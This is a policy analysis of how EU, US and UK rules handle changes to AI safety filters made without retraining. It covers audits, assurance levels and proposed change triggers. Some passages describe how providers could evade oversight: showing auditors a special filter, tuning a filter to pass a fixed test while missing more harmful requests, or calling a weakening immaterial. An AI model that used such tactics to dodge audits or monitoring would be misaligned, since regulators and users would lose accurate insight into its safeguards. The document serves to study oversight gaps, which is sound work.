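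This definition can cover a filter change that leaves the model's weights alone, because it depends on how the change affects the system. Suppose a company sells software that marks exams and explains the marks to students, with a filter that blocks harmful explanations. If the first assessment covered filter thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 counts as a planned change. Raising it to 0.8 is unplanned, so the company needs a new assessment if the additional harmful explanations the filter misses affect the system's compliance.

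These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until the provider makes a significant change to their design and must then comply in full. A provider therefore has a reason to put off a major improvement to its filter, or to argue that the improvement isn't significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

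The filter on a general chatbot will rarely count as high-risk under the amended Act. A filter against biological weapons could easily meet the Act's definition of a safety component, which includes components intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. But a safety component is high-risk only in certain settings, such as critical infrastructure or a regulated product that needs an outside assessment.

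### General-purpose models in the EU

Models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI, which already apply. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties and can follow the code of practice to show that they meet them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists input and output filtering as a safety mitigation. It also treats copies of a model with different mitigations as different versions, so a provider can't ignore a filter change just because the weights are the same.

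Before releasing a model, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation.

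A provider that deliberately changes its model must finish the risk assessment and the report update based on it before releasing the change. If it discovers a problem later, as Anthropic did on its human-feedback platforms, it has a reasonable time to respond. The provider normally sends the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its approval, with a changelog, version number and date.

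How well this works for filters depends on what the provider wrote in the first report. Suppose the provider wrote that the risk is acceptable as long as the filter misses no more than 6% of harmful biology requests. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would break that condition, so the provider would have to reassess the risk before making the change. If the provider had mentioned only "effective classifiers", it could argue that nothing material had changed. The AI Office could prevent many such arguments by asking for numerical conditions.

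Signatories must also test how well their mitigations work, taking into account whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated them. Testing only the classifier would therefore be too narrow. The code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks, but it lets providers reuse earlier work that still applies.

The code requires providers to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) are unchanged. This exemption doesn't mention mitigations such as filters, so a provider that had changed only its filter could argue that it didn't have to make the six-monthly update.

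Abraham and Bucknall object more generally that regulators rarely tie terms such as "material change" to clear thresholds for behaviour. The Commission's guidelines set a threshold for substantial modification, but it is based on computing power and mainly concerns further training. Editing a filter's settings takes almost no computing power, so a provider could switch the filter off without approaching that threshold. Another part of the code, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, commits signatories to keeping their model documentation up to date, but not to retesting.

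The Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's powers. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers also cover providers that haven't signed the code.

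The July amendment also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT and the Claude apps. The office can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data, and can inspect its premises in the EU. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office could therefore obtain a filter's settings and traffic logs, which outside testers rarely see. But it can use these powers only to enforce duties in the Act, and no provision requires a provider to retest an ordinary chatbot's filter after every change.

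### A ban that depends on safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans the sale of any system that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The EU gives content classifiers and filters as examples of these safeguards, so a filter can determine whether a product is legal.

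An image model's legality could therefore depend on whether it has a working filter. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. They must also let the provider correct misuse that people observe or report, so passing one test before launch isn't enough.

The ban doesn't specify a new test after each filter change. It applies when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, so it is unclear how regulators would treat a provider that launched with a good filter and weakened it six months later. The requirement to correct misuse suggests the duty continues after launch, but the rule is too new for courts to have settled the question.

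### Audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, which include assessing the risks from its service and taking reasonable steps to reduce them. The auditor then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations.

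Audits under the Digital Services Act can cover AI filters when a platform includes a chatbot, as X does with Grok. The July amendment to the AI Act makes the Digital Services Act's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the starting point for assessing AI systems built into very large platforms.

The audit covers the company's conduct over a period, during which it may have used several versions of a filter. Auditors of company controls normally test the old and new controls separately if they differ substantially. Suppose a platform used a filter threshold of 0.5 for eight months of the year and 0.8 for the other four. If harmful requests were spread evenly over the year, the average miss rate would be 7.3%, which matches neither version's rate. An auditor who took all the test inputs from the first eight months would report 5% and fail to detect the change.

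A change made early in the audited year may also take more than a year to become public, because the audit is annual and the company has up to three months after receiving the report to publish it. However, the company must assess risks before introducing a function likely to have a critical impact on them. A large change to a filter might qualify, but the company decides that first and the auditor reviews the decision afterwards.

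### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. These duties are therefore relevant to a filter against biological weapons but not to one against ordinary fraud.

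Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could count filter changes as modifications, but because the law refers to modifying the model, it could also reasonably argue that only changes to the weights count.

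The law's ban on false statements may matter more for filters. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer reports truthfully in March that its filter misses 5% of harmful biology requests, then raises the threshold in June. If it repeats the 5% figure to customers in July, the statement is false. It is less clear whether leaving the March report online would break the law.

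The law exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. This would probably protect a company that didn't know its filter was off, as appears to have happened with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. The exemption is fair to honest companies, but it weakens the incentive to check, because a company that never measures its filter's coverage is less likely to know that a claim is false. A regulator could argue that relying on an unchecked claim isn't reasonable.

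New York's RAISE Act follows the California law closely and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, while California normally gives them 15 days. Under either law, a filter failure that causes no harm may well not count as an incident.

The table shows what each set of rules would require if a provider raised the threshold to 0.8 and left the model alone.

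| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Complete a new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance |
| EU code of practice | In use, but voluntary | Reassess the risk before release if the change materially undermines the Model Report |
| AI Act, ban on sexual abuse material | Started on 2 December | Keep the safeguards adequate; no set retest |
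| Digital Services Act | In force | Possibly assess the risk first; answer for the change at the annual audit |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a new report if the change counts as a substantial modification; avoid repeating outdated claims |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same as in California |

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of a legally required audit still need to know how much confidence its result deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies. At higher levels, auditors assume less, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the whole company, whereas lower-level audits support conclusions mainly about one system.

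| Level | What an auditor could conclude about a filter | Access needed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The tested filter performed as reported, if the company's information is correct | Limited, with heavy reliance on the company | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | The company's claims also fit evidence that the auditor has checked, including evidence about its wider practices | More non-public information | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
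| AAL-3 | The conclusion depends on few untested assumptions and covers all relevant systems and processes | Deeper access across the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Enough to rule out such deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access could include a model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and staff interviews. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

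A provider that runs a special filter for its auditor could pass an AAL-1 audit, since the auditor largely accepts the provider's account of what is running. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of noticing, partly because the methods at that level include statistically comparing the audited and deployed systems. Only an AAL-4 audit would rule out the deception, and nobody can yet carry one out.

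An audit at any level can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them fails. A finding about the hypothetical filter might be that it misses 5% of harmful test inputs, provided that the threshold is 0.5 or lower, the classifier has a specified hash and all API traffic passes through it. If an engineer raised the threshold to 0.8, monitoring software would mark the finding as expired the same day.

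Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings and live behaviour.

If the conditions covered only the classifier file, the finding would still apply after the threshold change. But covering every trivial edit might make the finding expire each week, and customers would soon ignore the warnings. Allowing any threshold of "0.5 or lower" keeps the finding from expiring when the provider makes the filter stricter.

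The levels have no legal force. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the regulator of US company auditors, that could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. They also recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which could give developers a commercial reason to meet the standard before any law adopts it.

### Three triggers and one threshold change

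Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty.

- **Capability:** The provider must fully re-evaluate the system if a change shifts benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters how often the system refuses requests in a fixed safety test, or introduces a new dangerous capability.
- **Drift:** The provider must update its documentation if answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount.
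- **Component:** The provider must log and disclose any change to parts such as classifiers, system prompts or routing within a fixed period.

It is up to regulators to set the limits. Suppose a regulator chooses 5 percentage points for the safety test and 2% of prompts for drift, and the provider raises its filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8.

The component trigger should apply immediately. But the provider could argue that it changed a setting and not the classifier, so the regulator should mention thresholds explicitly.

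The drift trigger wouldn't apply if the test used ordinary traffic. Among 10,000 prompts, ten of them harmful, the new threshold would let through about 150 more harmless prompts and, on average, fewer than one more harmful prompt. The filter's decision would change for about 1.5% of prompts, which is below the limit, and almost all of that change looks like an improvement.

Whether the capability trigger applies depends on what the regulator measures. If it tests the filter alone on 1,000 harmful inputs, the share blocked falls from 95% to 88%, a 7-point drop that exceeds the limit, so the provider must re-evaluate the system. If it tests the complete system and the model itself refuses 900 of the 1,000 requests, the number of harmful answers that reach users rises from five to 12. That number has more than doubled, but the change is only 0.7 points, so the provider does not have to re-evaluate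 the system.

A regulator could fix this by testing the filter separately or by limiting the relative increase in harmful answers. Otherwise, the component trigger might be the only one that applies, and it requires disclosure but no new test.

### Objections to the triggers

Providers can tailor a filter to any fixed test. A provider that knew the 1,000 harmful inputs could train its filter to give them all very high scores, then raise the threshold to 0.8 without changing its test result. The filter would then miss many more harmful requests outside the test. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test regularly or giving qualified outsiders private test prompts, but accept that neither would completely solve the problem.

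People can also reasonably disagree about which behaviours to measure and how much change to allow. A limit of 5 points might be far too loose for biological weapons and needlessly strict for rude language. Abraham and Bucknall leave these questions open and expect providers to negotiate hard over the numbers.

The component trigger could also produce too many notices. A provider that adjusts thresholds for 30 categories once a week would file about 1,560 notices a year, and a regulator could easily overlook the one for a change that weakened the biology filter. If providers had to state in each notice whether they expected the change to raise or lower the miss rate, the regulator could read the notices of expected increases first.

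The proposal works best for services that a provider hosts itself. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model with a different filter or none, and the company may never find out. For hosted services, Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, so such rules are compatible with fast-moving technology.

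### Contracts that restrict outside tests

Outsiders could check whether providers report changes honestly, but the providers' terms may forbid it. Abraham and Bucknall found six companies' terms restrictive. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build or support competing products, and that wording might be broad enough to cover benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, also prohibits benchmarking.

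Cohere had the highest percentage score on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, so a company can publish a lot about its models while its terms limit outsiders' ability to check it. Companies do enforce such terms. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. That dispute between competitors is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic auditor. But a small research group may still avoid the risk, since losing its account could end the project.

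Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protection for good-faith research and auditing.

The EU code of practice already protects some evaluators. Its signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' data or endanger the public, and must follow the provider's procedure for disclosing weaknesses. The provider can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

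These evaluators also get both the most capable version of the model on the market and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. They could send the same requests to both to estimate how much the safeguards block, then repeat the comparison after a filter change. However, the provider sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it needn't give access to a model it considers at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. Anyone it doesn't choose still has to rely on the ordinary terms of service.

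### Voluntary testing in the UK

In the UK, AISI tests models before release only if companies agree to provide them. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that comparable American organisations did get access. The EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked Mythos 5.1 and had just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks.

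The British government didn't criticise Anthropic. Its spokesperson stressed that AISI was still working with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, and OpenAI was reportedly going to withhold new models too. The government's announcement in October that AISI would keep its early access eased the immediate problem but gave AISI no legal right to that access.

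After the dispute, Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for mandatory testing. Miles Brundage, the lead author of the assurance-level proposal, worried about the precedent because AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said he expected more refusals because the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset. If McBride is right, a British law might not be enough, because an American company could face pressure from its own government to break the law or leave the British market.

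The dispute matters for filters because Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1 but looser filters. Without access to Mythos, AISI could still test Fable from an ordinary account after release, but it would find it much harder to learn what Fable's filters were blocking. Even full access before launch would cover only the filters that existed then, and deeper access after release is also voluntary.
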